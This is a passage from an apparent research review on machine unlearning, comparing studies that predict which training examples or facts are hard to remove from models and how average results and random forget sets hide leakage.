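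Their method, HAMU, recalculates κ from a batch of examples before each step, picks the best step for that value, and can stop once κ passes the upper threshold. In their experiments, hardness rose as unlearning went on, probably because fewer directions were left that could serve both aims. So even for a fixed forget set, the κ measured on the original model describes only the first step.

Chen and colleagues varied hardness by using CIFAR-10 forget sets that ranged from images of a single class, with none of that class left in the retained data, to a random mix of all classes. Hardness rose almost linearly with the share of mixed images (a correlation of about 0.99). When three-quarters of the set was mixed, only HAMU noticeably improved either forgetting or performance on the retained data without worsening the other. Gradient ascent reduced performance on both the forget set and the retained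 data, while fine-tuning and SCRUB improved it on both.

HAMU also did better than the alternatives on a version of TOFU with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Average hardness there was 0.00061 when the retained data included paraphrases of the forget set and 0.00040 when it didn't. Only HAMU and GradDiff both raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss, and HAMU changed both losses more.

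Both versions of HAMU also failed when the forget set was fully random. One hurt performance on the retained data, and the other didn't unlearn. But a model retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 would still classify most of those images correctly, so under the retraining standard there is little to remove. Chen and colleagues count a higher loss on the forget set as success even if retraining wouldn't raise it, so their hardest case is hard mainly because it demands more forgetting than retraining would produce.

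In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) found a different warning sign for whole requests. They had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn questions about one Wikipedia topic at a time. The more spread out the model's internal representations of a topic's questions were, the worse the model performed afterwards on everything else (a correlation of −0.71). The model's confidence on the questions was almost uncorrelated with this performance (−0.02).

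The similarity between the forget set's gradients and those of a general-knowledge test did not predict the damage either (also −0.02). This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues compared the forget set with the data the method was trying to protect, and their theory covers one step at a time. Patil and colleagues used test questions on unrelated subjects and looked at the damage after a whole run.

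Patil and colleagues then left out the 10% of each forget set that was least like the rest and unlearned only what remained. This gave a better balance between removal and general performance than unlearning the full set or a random subset. The model largely forgot the omitted questions too, because unlearning similar questions affected them. Unlearning an unusual question can therefore harm general performance more in one request than in another, depending on what else the request contains, and no score calculated from that question alone could reflect the difference.

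### Forecasting which facts will return

A model that seems to have forgotten something may regain it after further training. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signals inside an unlearned model could predict this. These signals should have an advantage over a score from the original model, which can't reflect what unlearning did.

Researchers examined 398 public models that had been through one of eight unlearning methods on TOFU. Each test question pointed to an author the model was supposed to forget, without giving the name. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and checked whether part of the name was among the ten highest-ranked words. They counted only questions where the model did not give the name in its answer. Scores were scaled so that a retrained model scores 0 and the original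 model scores 1. The median unlearned model scored 0.69.

Song and colleagues then applied the same further training to some of these models and the retrained one, and measured how much of the forgotten material came back beyond what the retrained model gained. Models with higher scores regained more (a correlation of 0.35) and did so in fewer steps (−0.70). The link remained when they compared models unlearned by the same method (0.45). It was weaker (0.18) among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, where a warning would be most useful.

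The forecast failed to predict which individual facts would return. The measure is the chance that a fact that returned had a higher score than one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Signal before further training | Accuracy at picking the fact that returned |
|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.582 |
| Best of six membership inference attacks | 0.579 |
| Jacobian lens, broader set of words | 0.555 |
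| Jacobian lens, as planned in advance | 0.504 |

Adding the lens score to the other signals improved the forecast by only 0.0002. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a route that many facts share, instead of erasing the facts one by one. They think further training then reopens the route and largely determines which facts come back. This would explain why the score describes a model better than it describes any single fact, but they didn't test this directly.

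The score also stopped being a useful warning once models were trained to lower it. With the strongest penalty, the average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned rose from 28% to 39%. The training had suppressed the signal without removing the knowledge behind it.

Forecasts for single facts have worked somewhat better in a much simpler kind of model. A knowledge-graph embedding stores one row of numbers for each entity, such as a person or place, and one for each type of relation. It scores a fact such as "Maria Ortiz, born in, Lisbon" using only the rows for its two entities and its relation. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) found that unlearning a fact shifts the rows for its two entities, which also makes the model less accurate on other true facts about them. Later training on ordinary new data moves the rows back, which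 restores accuracy on those other facts but also brings back the forgotten one.

Because so few weights affect each fact, Fazel and colleagues could calculate in advance how later training would change its score. The calculated and actual changes had a median correlation of 0.50, but only 0.23 when compared by rank, so the calculation may have predicted a few large recoveries better than it ordered the rest. In a language model, each fact depends on many more weights, so the same calculation would have to cover a large part of the network.

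## Can difficulty be predicted before or during training?

Scores computed from a finished model, such as the circuit-based score in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, come too late to help a developer choose training data or settings that would make later removal easier. Before training, the developer has only the data and perhaps a base model to fine-tune. During training, the developer can also record how strongly each example affects the weight updates. The evidence that these records predict difficulty is much stronger than the evidence for predicting it from the data alone.

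### How the training text is written

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned language models on invented facts, varying only how the text expressed them. One collection had 862 facts about 100 invented people and their families, and the other used the invented authors in TOFU. The researchers then ran gradient ascent or task arithmetic on new wordings of the facts to be removed.

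Each score measures the trade-off between forgetting and retention over an unlearning run. A score of 0.5 means the model loses the targeted and retained facts at the same rate, and a higher score means it loses the targeted ones faster. These scores are for gradient ascent on one new wording of each targeted fact.

| Training text | Llama 2, invented families | Gemma 2, invented families | Llama 2, TOFU authors |
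|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three wordings of the targeted facts only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings of the retained facts only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Three wordings of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Passages that mix targeted and retained facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Passages targeted as a whole | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Mixed passages with one sentence per fact | 0.61 | 0.57 | not tested |

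Paraphrasing only the targeted facts lowered the score in all 12 combinations of model, data and unlearning method, though by only 0.01 on TOFU. Repetition could explain this, because three wordings also gave the model three times as many examples of each fact. Repetition is a weaker explanation for why paraphrasing every fact raised the score in 11 of the 12 combinations, since targeted and retained facts then had equal exposure. The researchers suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organised way, which makes them easier to remove separately.

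Shared passages had a larger effect. When a passage mixed targeted and retained facts, most scores were close to 0.5, so unlearning barely distinguished between the two. The main exception was gradient ascent on TOFU, where the researchers used a third of the usual learning rate.

Giving each fact its own sentence raised Llama's score on the invented families from 0.50 to 0.61. This is the best evidence that layout matters, because the facts and their grouping into passages stayed the same. The improvement from targeting whole passages is harder to interpret, because the targeted facts changed from 100 scattered across many people to all the facts about ten people.

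A developer can check for paraphrases and mixed passages before training, and could put a person's home address in a separate sentence in case someone later asks to have it removed. But the study compares whole training sets and doesn't predict which individual facts will be hard to remove. Counts of how often a fact appears in a corpus have the same limitation.

### Forecasting memorization before training

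Another approach is to predict which examples a model will memorize, assuming that memorized examples leave more to remove. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested whether they could use a small model to predict what a large one would memorize, in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023). They counted a passage as memorized if a model given 32 tokens of it produced the next 32 exactly.

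A 12-billion-parameter model memorized 95.6% of the passages that a 70-million-parameter model had memorized, but the smaller model had memorized only 19.7% of the larger model's passages. A 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized 79.5% of them. About a sixth of the way through its training, the 12-billion-parameter model could recite only half of the passages that it had already trained on and would recite at the end. A developer therefore can't conclude that the full model won't memorize a passage just because a smaller model or an early checkpoint didn't.

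Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, had more success with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million short passages and recorded which ones it memorized, excluding any the base model could already reproduce. They then trained a classifier to predict those outcomes from measurements on the base model, including how improbable each passage was under that model, how large its gradient was, and how much its loss fell after one training step.

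The table compares this classifier with one whose only input was how much ordinary compression software could shrink the text. Accuracy is the chance that the classifier ranks a memorized passage above one the model didn't memorize, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training text | Share memorized | Accuracy, text alone | Accuracy, all measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.997 |
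| Books | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.999 |
| Mathematics | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.983 |
| Computer code | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.944 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.900 |
| Company emails | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.985 |

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes a linear relation between text entropy and memorization, in which simpler text is easier to memorize. The middle columns show that such a trend can hold on average but predict individual passages poorly. The base model provided most of the predictive power.

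A classifier with high accuracy can also give mostly false warnings when memorization is rare. Only about 6% of the web passages that the classifier ranked in the top 0.1% were memorized. The ranking is still useful for choosing which web passages to inspect, because in a second sample the top 1% contained 94.6% of the memorized ones. For chatbot conversations, the top 1% contained only 7.2% of the memorized ones.

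This is the closest researchers have come to a validated forecast before the target model trains, although the classifier needs results from one earlier fine-tuning run and predicts memorization rather than removal difficulty. Borkar and colleagues found that some memorized passages already had a low loss under the base model, while others had a high loss. A model retrained without these passages would probably still assign the first kind much higher probability, so the two kinds would need different amounts of unlearning. No published study appears to have forecast removal difficulty for a neural network before training and then checked the forecast by unlearning.

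### Adding up gradients during training

Sepahvand and colleagues estimate difficulty from the gradients that each example produces during training. If an example's gradient stays small throughout, the example never moves the weights much, so a model trained without it should end up in nearly the same place. Their score, the per-instance privacy loss, is

$$P(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[f_t(\lVert g(x,w)\rVert)\big]$$

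Here g(x,w) is the gradient of the loss on example x for a model with weights w, and E averages over the weights that training might have reached at step t. The function f_t rises with the size of the gradient and with the chance that x is in the batch. C_t is a coefficient that weights step t.

The theory assumes that training adds random noise to every update. More noise lowers the score because it hides the effect of any one example. In the simplest case, where every batch contains all the data, each step adds an amount to the score roughly proportional to the squared gradient divided by the squared noise level.

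P(x) is an upper limit on the Rényi divergence between models trained with x and models trained without it. Sepahvand and colleagues combine this limit with an earlier analysis of noisy fine-tuning on the retain set, and prove that unlearning x takes at most about

$$k=A\,\ln\!\left(\frac{B\,P(x)+C\varepsilon_1}{\delta-\varepsilon_2}\right)$$

steps. δ is the divergence from retraining that the developer will accept, and A, B and C are constants. The two ε terms reflect how far ordinary training stopped from the distribution it would eventually settle into. Fine-tuning continues past that stopping point, so the guarantee can't bring the divergence below ε₂.

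The logarithm appears because each step shrinks the remaining difference by a constant proportion. If A is 100 and the ε terms are negligible (invented values), doubling the privacy loss adds about 69 steps, whether it rises from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. But the formula gives only an upper bound on the number of steps an example needs. An example with a high privacy loss could still be quick to unlearn, so the score needs testing.

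### Testing the privacy losses

Sepahvand and colleagues estimated the losses from 35 evenly spaced checkpoints saved during one training run. They computed every example's gradient at each checkpoint and treated each example's contribution as constant between checkpoints. This took about 20% of the training time.

Ordinary training adds no deliberate noise, so ranking examples for those models required assuming a small amount. The exact amount had little effect on the rankings once it was low. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, rankings at noise levels of 0.001 and 0.0005 had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.70 for rankings at 0.01 and 0.001.

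Researchers ranked the training images by privacy loss and chose five forget sets of 1,000 images each: the lowest-ranked, the highest-ranked, and those around the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. They then fine-tuned the model on the retained images and measured how long it took to come within 5% of the retrained model's score.

On CIFAR-10, sets with higher average privacy losses took longer to unlearn, with or without added noise. For training without noise, this relationship held for forget-set accuracy, a membership inference attack and a poisoning test. In the poisoning test, the researchers hid known random patterns in the forget images and looked for traces of them in the unlearned model. For accuracy, the relationship also held on SVHN, with a newer type of image model, and with L1-sparse fine-tuning.

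In another test, the researchers matched up equivalent parts of a model and a retrained model, then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how far the loss rose. Before unlearning, this rise, or barrier, was higher for forget sets with higher privacy losses. After fine-tuning, it fell to about the height of the barrier between two retrained models.

These results support ranking groups of images by privacy loss when the developer plans to unlearn by fine-tuning. They don't show that the score can rank individual images, and they may not apply to relabelling methods. SalUn, a relabelling method, did best on the most memorized CIFAR-10 images in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Because privacy losses correlate strongly with a proxy for memorization, the ranking might be reversed for SalUn.

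The theory is weaker for groups of examples. Sepahvand and colleagues calculated a bound for each forget set as a whole, but the bound was about the same for sets that took different numbers of steps to unlearn. They therefore used the average of the individual losses, which ignores how the examples in a request affect one another. The differences between sets also began to fade when each contained 10,000 images. That is about a fifth of CIFAR-10's training images, so each set mixes images with a wide range of scores.

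### Cheaper signals

Sepahvand and colleagues compared privacy losses with five simpler measures. Three were based on the size of an example's gradient, either halfway through training, at the end, or averaged over training. The fourth was the model's average confidence in the correct label. The fifth, EL2N, is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct label, which they calculated at one checkpoint midway through training.

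All five measures correlated strongly with privacy losses. The average gradient had the strongest correlation but took the most compute, because it needs a gradient for every example throughout training. A measure from a single checkpoint is probably enough to sort examples into broad groups, but privacy losses were better for finding the hardest ones. When the researchers picked the top 600, 1,000 or 2,000 images by privacy loss, average confidence, average gradient or EL2N, the sets picked by privacy loss took longest to unlearn.

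Average confidence also works as a substitute for the memorization score. *RUM*, which unlearns images in groups, improved results about as much when Zhao and colleagues sorted the images by average confidence as when they used the memorization score. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) compares how much computation such substitutes need and how accurate they are. One alternative, holdout retraining, trains the finished model on new data and measures how much its predictions on the original examples change.

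| Substitute and dataset | Correlation with memorization | Time, relative to retraining once |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, CIFAR-10 | −0.80 | 17% |
| Average confidence, CIFAR-100 | −0.91 | 8% |
| Holdout retraining, CIFAR-10 | 0.67 | 16% |
| Holdout retraining, CIFAR-100 | 0.62 | 3% |

The negative correlations mean that models are less confident during training about the examples they memorize. Holdout retraining is less accurate, but a developer who recorded nothing during training can still use it.

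*LoReUn* (2025) reports that the CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss before unlearning were much harder to unlearn than those with the highest loss. Average confidence would predict the opposite, because the model is usually confident about images with a low loss. The conflict may come from different definitions of success. Ordinary photographs need little unlearning if the goal is to match a model retrained without them, but it is hard to make a model misclassify them.

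### Turning gradient sizes into a guarantee

*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses gradient sizes to set how much noise a deletion needs. The method fine-tunes the model on the retained data with added noise, which hides any remaining trace of the deleted example. It adjusts the noise to the example being deleted, whereas the usual approach adds enough for the most influential example anyone might delete.

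For training without random noise, the developer keeps one running total for each example and updates it at every step:

$$N_i\leftarrow c\,N_i+\eta\,\lVert g_i\rVert$$

Here g_i is the example's gradient, η is the learning rate, and c is at most 1. The noise needed to delete an example is proportional to the final total. If c is 0.99, a gradient from 100 steps before the end counts 37% as much as an equal gradient at the last step, so an example needs more noise if its large gradients come late in training.

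Benarroch and colleagues used ridge regression to test a version for noisy training, predicting distance from the camera using 38,400 patches of indoor photographs. The noise needed varied about tenfold across five representative patches. The median patch needed one-eleventh of the noise required to cover every patch. With a strict guarantee (ε = 0.1), the prediction error after deleting one of the five patches was mostly between 0.8 and 3.0 metres, compared with 4.5 metres when the noise had to cover the worst case.

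In ridge regression, these noise levels follow from the data, the starting weights and the training settings, so a developer could in principle calculate them before training, though this depends on the model's simple mathematics. The guarantee for training without noise requires a convex loss, which has no separate valleys for training to fall into, and Benarroch and colleagues leave deep networks as an open problem. Their guarantee also uses a slightly different standard, comparing the model after deletion with one that trained without the example and then went through the same noisy fine-tuning.

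### Easy to learn, hard to forget?

How quickly a model learns an example may not help a developer predict how hard that example will be to remove. In *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, Pan, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared how readily each example's loss fell early in training with the number of unlearning steps needed to push its estimated influence below a threshold. They used two image collections and a set of film reviews. Across 60 runs, the rank correlations were weak and inconsistent, ranging from roughly −0.2 to 0.2.

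Speed of learning, by itself, appears to be a poor predictor of removal difficulty. Pan and colleagues conclude that the examples easiest to fit are often the hardest to delete, but their correlations are too weak to support this, and another of their results suggests the opposite. On CIFAR-10, examples in sharply curved parts of the loss tended to be hard to learn (curvature had a correlation of −0.42 with ease of learning) and also hard to forget (0.57 with forgetting cost).

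They also propose a way to narrow the mismatch during training. For each example, they estimate how far the final weights would move if it were removed:

$$\text{UGS}(x)=\lVert H^{-1}g(x)\rVert$$

where g(x) is the example's gradient at the end of training and H describes the curvature of the average loss. In a flat direction, even a small gradient can mean a large movement. Dual-aware training adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One grows when this sensitivity varies widely between examples, and the other grows when the distributions of learning and forgetting scores differ.

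| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Mismatch | Unlearning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.1% | 0.31 | 3.84 s |
| CIFAR-10, dual-aware | 93.0% | 0.15 | 1.04 s |
| Film reviews, ordinary | 89.0% | 0.28 | 0.90 s |
| Film reviews, dual-aware | 88.9% | 0.13 | 0.30 s |
| MNIST digits, ordinary | 99.1% | 0.21 | 0.71 s |
| MNIST digits, dual-aware | 99.1% | 0.10 | 0.20 s |

The method lengthened training by 4% to 8%. Training directly penalised mismatch, so its fall is unsurprising, and the shorter unlearning times are more informative. These times are best read as ratios, because Pan and colleagues list a retraining time of 12.7 seconds for CIFAR-10, which is surprisingly short for 200 passes through the data on the laptop they used.

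If the speed-up holds in larger models, the same example can be easy or hard to remove depending on how the developer trained the model. A score computed from the data alone would not reflect that difference or the effect of training order.

### The privacy onion effect

A prediction can also become outdated when other examples are removed from the training set. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured how vulnerable each CIFAR-10 training image was to a strong membership inference attack. They then deleted the 5,000 most vulnerable images, retrained, and attacked the remaining 45,000.

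The attack was set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images that had not been in training. On the full dataset, it correctly identified 1.5% of the training images. The rate for the 45,000 safer images alone was 0.1%, so deleting the others should have made the attack about 15 times less successful. After the deletion, however, the attack identified 0.6% of the remaining images, because some that had been safe had become vulnerable.

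Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the effect. It wasn't due to chance, because two independent sets of measurements agreed almost perfectly. Nor was it due to the smaller dataset, because the attack stayed about as successful after they deleted 5,000 random images or the 5,000 least vulnerable to it. The effect also remained after they removed duplicates.

The researchers also replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from CIFAR-100, which gave the network new unusual images to memorize. The remaining images stayed just as exposed, so the deletions had not simply freed up room for the network to memorize them.

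The best explanation is that an unusual image can be less vulnerable while similar but even more unusual images are in the data. For ten images that became much more vulnerable, deleting 25 carefully chosen images produced 56% of the increase caused by deleting all 5,000. Deleting the examples that determine a support vector machine's boundary has the same effect.

Vulnerability to attack and removal difficulty are distinct, but both depend on how differently a model behaves with and without an example. A developer who scores every image once and then processes a year of deletion requests could therefore be using an outdated ranking. Carlini and colleagues also describe a possible attack in which someone requests the deletion of chosen images to expose another person's.

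Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same effect in language models. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on encyclopedia text with email addresses inserted, each appearing only once, and collected the addresses it produced in response to 25,000 prompts. When they deleted those addresses and fine-tuned the base model again, the new model produced others. The same prompts stopped yielding addresses only after four rounds of deletion. Repeating the training without deletions revealed fewer new addresses, so chance alone doesn't explain the result.

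Later training data can also change exposure. The model didn't produce 177 addresses soon after seeing them, but they became extractable after it trained on similar text. Removing the text that overlapped with the names in those addresses and repeating that part of training left only 10 of them extractable. A signal recorded just after the model sees an example can therefore underestimate how exposed the example will be at the end of training.

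Some of these changes may still be predictable. Addresses that the model produced only after others were deleted had lower perplexity in the original model than addresses it never produced. A developer could have flagged some of them before the first deletion, though not with certainty.

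## What do average removal results hide, and how should results be reported?

When some examples are much harder to remove than others, two methods with the same average removal rate can leave very different numbers of hard examples in the model. Consider a hypothetical forget set of 1,000 examples, 950 easy and 50 hard. One method removes 98% of the easy examples and 40% of the hard ones, for a total of 931 + 20 = 951. Its average is 95.1%, but 30 hard examples remain. A second method removes 96% of the easy examples and 78% of the hard ones, for a total of 912 + 39 = 951. Its average is also 95.1%, but only 11 hard examples remain.

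Random forget sets make this difference easy to miss because most of the examples in them are ordinary. If 5% of the training data is hard to remove, a random set of 200 examples contains about ten hard ones, which barely affect the average.

A random sample of examples to remove may leave out the rarest ones entirely. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, illustrate this with phone numbers in emails from the energy company Enron. Houston's area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times, while Allentown's, 484, occurs once. A random 1% of the emails has a one-in-a-hundred chance of including the Allentown number. A fixed benchmark can also miss hard examples, since TOFU's default forget set is only of medium difficulty.

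### One rule for every example, or a rule for each

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) warned early, in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, that common tests miss much of what unlearning leaves behind. They distinguish population membership inference attacks, which apply one rule to every example, from per-example attacks, which fit a separate rule to each.

Suppose an odd photograph has a loss of about 3.0 in models that never trained on it, and about 1.5 in models that trained on it and then unlearned it. A population attack might treat any loss below 0.5 as a sign of training. It would label the photograph "unseen" in both cases, so the removal would look complete. A cut-off of 2.25, set for this photograph alone, would distinguish the two cases.

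Hayes and colleagues' per-example attack, U-LiRA, starts from two groups of models for each image. One group trained on the image and then unlearned it, and the other never trained on it. The attack fits a bell curve to each group's confidence in the correct label. For a new model with (rescaled) confidence o, the estimated probability that it once trained on the image is

$$p=\frac{N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+N(o;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)}$$

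where N is the height of a bell curve at o, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. The subscript u marks the models that unlearned the image, and n marks those that never trained on it. After perfect unlearning the curves coincide and p is always one half.

To test this, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They ran unlearning on 40 forget sets per classifier, each with 200 random images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Before unlearning, both kinds of attack were right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After SCRUB or L1-sparse fine-tuning, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which on its own would suggest nearly complete removal, but the per-example attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's.

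The two attacks did equally well before unlearning, so the difference comes from what unlearning does. SCRUB, for example, stops when accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on similar unseen images. This rule matches the average, which is roughly what a population attack tests, but some images end up short of their own targets and others go past them. Every method in the study made some forget-set images easier to identify than before.

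A test on PaLM 2, a Google language model, showed the same problem with stopping points. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 planted items: random strings, invented private facts and false answers. They then unlearned each type by fine-tuning the model on the other data. The per-example attack stayed at least about 80% accurate for the private facts and false answers. For the random strings, its accuracy dropped sharply after two passes, then rose again because the loss on those strings had overshot its level in models never trained on them.

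They also tried dropping each string from the unlearning batches once it reached its own target. This didn't work well, because unlearning the remaining strings kept pushing the finished ones past their targets. The attack was still more than 75% accurate at the end.

### Which examples the test includes

Hayes and colleagues still drew their image forget sets at random within a class. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead chose images by how easily an attack could identify them. Their framework, RULI, first runs a standard per-example attack on models that have not undergone unlearning. It labels images that the attack identifies easily "vulnerable" and those it can hardly identify "protected".

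They compared forget sets of 600 random images, 600 from one class, 600 vulnerable images, and a mixture of 600 vulnerable and 600 protected ones. Each figure in the table is the share of unlearned images that the attack correctly flags. The attack also wrongly flags 1% of the images that the model never trained on, so guessing would give a figure of 1%.

| Images under attack (CIFAR-10) | L1-sparse | SCRUB | Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | NegGrad+ |
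|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 3% | 7% | 4% |
| One class | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Vulnerable only | 1% | 5% | 6% | 21% |
| Protected, from the mixture | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Vulnerable, from the mixture | 1.9% | 8.5% | 22.8% | 18.5% |

In the mixture, nearly all the leakage came from the vulnerable half. Average accuracy didn't reveal this. After SCRUB and gradient ascent, forget-set accuracy differed from the retrained model's by almost the same amount (7.5 and 7.75 points), but the attack found more than twice as many vulnerable images after gradient ascent as after SCRUB.

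For three of the four methods, vulnerable images were also easier to identify when the forget set included protected ones. Naderloui and colleagues suggest that each update averages over a batch, so ordinary images dilute the change that vulnerable ones need. They didn't test this explanation. Each figure in the table also comes from a single run, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

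In a further comparison, averaged over ten runs, the choice of images affected the results much more than the choice of attack. Naderloui and colleagues' own version of U-LiRA identified 1.1% of images from one class that SCRUB had unlearned. Replacing it with RULI's attack raised the rate to 1.7%. Keeping U-LiRA but attacking the vulnerable images in a mixture raised it to 8.6%, and making both changes raised it to 11.8%.

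RULI also tests privacy and efficacy separately, which earlier attacks had combined. The privacy test checks whether someone with only the unlearned model can tell that an example was once in the training data. The efficacy test checks whether the model's output on the example differs from a retrained model's. After L1-sparse fine-tuning, the privacy test identified 1.4% of the vulnerable images and the efficacy test identified 23.3%. The method hid most of these images from an outsider but did not reproduce the effect of retraining.

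### Rare details and the do-nothing baseline

Wei and colleagues tested whether rarity itself makes text leak more. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 Enron emails and unlearned 100 random ones. They then repeated the experiment after changing only the area code in each of the 100 emails to the rarest one. The retrained model is identical in both cases, so any difference must come from the area code. A third forget set held real emails with the rarest codes.

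The leakage score measures how much better an attack separates the forget set from unseen emails in the unlearned model than in the retrained one, so a score of zero means the attack separates them equally well in both models.

| Leakage score (GPT-2) | Random emails | Same emails, rare code | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
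| NegGrad+ | 0.293 | 0.435 | 0.511 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that random forget sets understate the risk to people with unusual data, and the table supports them. But the top row shows that the difference existed before unlearning. Gradient ascent cut the score by 50% for the random emails, 46% for the altered ones and 67% for the real rare ones. There was more to remove for rare details, as there is for memorized images, but gradient ascent wasn't consistently worse at removing them. Without the top row, a reader could blame the unlearning method for the whole gap.

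Random emails weren't always the mildest case, either. Gradient ascent made a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget too much, which pushed its score below zero, and the score was lower for the random emails (−0.625) than for the real rare ones (−0.517). Wei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score furthest from zero among the three forget sets, along with the worst perplexity.

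### Harm to the examples that stay

Averages over the retain set can hide damage in the same way. Naderloui and colleagues unlearned some vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, kept others in the training data, and measured accuracy on the ones they kept. The retrained model classified 96.2% of these correctly, compared with 70.1% after SCRUB and 45.1% after L1-sparse fine-tuning. Accuracy over all retained images was still 97.6% after SCRUB and 94.8% after L1-sparse fine-tuning.

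Retained examples can also lose privacy. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment, NegGrad+ made nearly 70% of the retained images in the tested class easier to identify as training data, and SCRUB and L1-sparse fine-tuning each did so for more than half. One likely reason is that these methods train further on the retained images, which can make the model overfit them.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect with population attacks in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*. An existing attack correctly labelled 70.9% of retained TinyImageNet images as training data before SCRUB and 86.0% afterwards. The share rose with all five removal methods they tried, including full retraining, which raised it from 80% to more than 90% on CIFAR-10.

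The share in that result doesn't account for false alarms, so it isn't enough to show that exact removal leaves retained data exposed. The share would also rise if the attack became more likely to label any image as training data, even with no real loss of privacy.

Fu and colleagues also built an attack for someone who can query the model before and after unlearning. It sorts examples as forgotten, retained or never seen, using the probability that each version gives the correct label. On one type of image classifier, it sorted between 57% and 96% of examples correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. Fu and colleagues drew their forget sets at random and chose not to study the most vulnerable examples, so these results are averages too.

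### Searching for the worst forget set

*Challenging Forgets* describes an automatic search for the hardest forget set. The search gives every training image a score between 0 and 1, then alternates between two optimization steps. The first unlearns the high-scoring images by raising the loss on them while lowering it on the rest. The second raises the scores of images whose loss is still low and lowers the other scores, keeping the sum of all scores fixed. After about 20 rounds, the highest-scoring images form the "worst-case" set.

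In principle, the outer level should also account for how each change in the scores would alter the unlearned model, but calculating this takes a lot of computation. The researchers avoid it by using only the sign of each gradient in the inner level. A tiny change in the scores almost never flips a sign, so they can treat that part of the calculation as zero.

They compared worst-case and random sets, each containing 10% of CIFAR-10. The gap in the table is the average distance from the retrained model, in percentage points, across four measures: accuracy on the forget, retained and test data, and the result of a population attack.

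| Gap from the retrained model | Random set | Worst-case set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning the last layers only | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| SCRUB | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| L1-sparse | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Random-label | 4.4 | 24.9 |
| SalUn | 1.9 | 24.5 |

For the first four methods, the "worst-case" set was easier to unlearn than a random one. The search looks for images that a model still classifies correctly after unlearning, and the retrained model also classified all of them correctly, whereas it misclassified 5.3% of the random set. Fine-tuning only the last layers nearly matched retraining because it left the model almost unchanged. The search therefore finds images that are hard to make a model misclassify, and doing nothing is adequate for them, as it is for other little-memorized images.

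The relabelling methods over-forgot these images, just as they over-forgot the little-memorized images in Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. After Random-label, the attack classified 97% of the worst-case images as unseen, compared with none after retraining.

The chosen images are mostly common and easy. In celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, many of the chosen images showed blond women, a typical combination in that data. They also contribute little to training. A CIFAR-10 model trained without the worst-case tenth of its training images reached 94.7% test accuracy, slightly more than one trained without a random tenth (94.4%).

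Because retrained models often still get high-confidence examples right, *PeriUn* (2026) leaves these examples out of the unlearning step. On CIFAR-100, unlearning only 30% of the forget set raised the tug-of-war score from 94.6 to 97.8 out of 100, but unlearning only 10% lowered it to 84.1.

The circuit-based difficulty score for language models also relies on this search. The mismatch with retraining matters less there, because TOFU uses fictitious authors. A search for the images on which the unlearned model differs most from the retrained one would fit the standard definition better, but it would require retraining a model for every candidate set.

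### Testing every possible request

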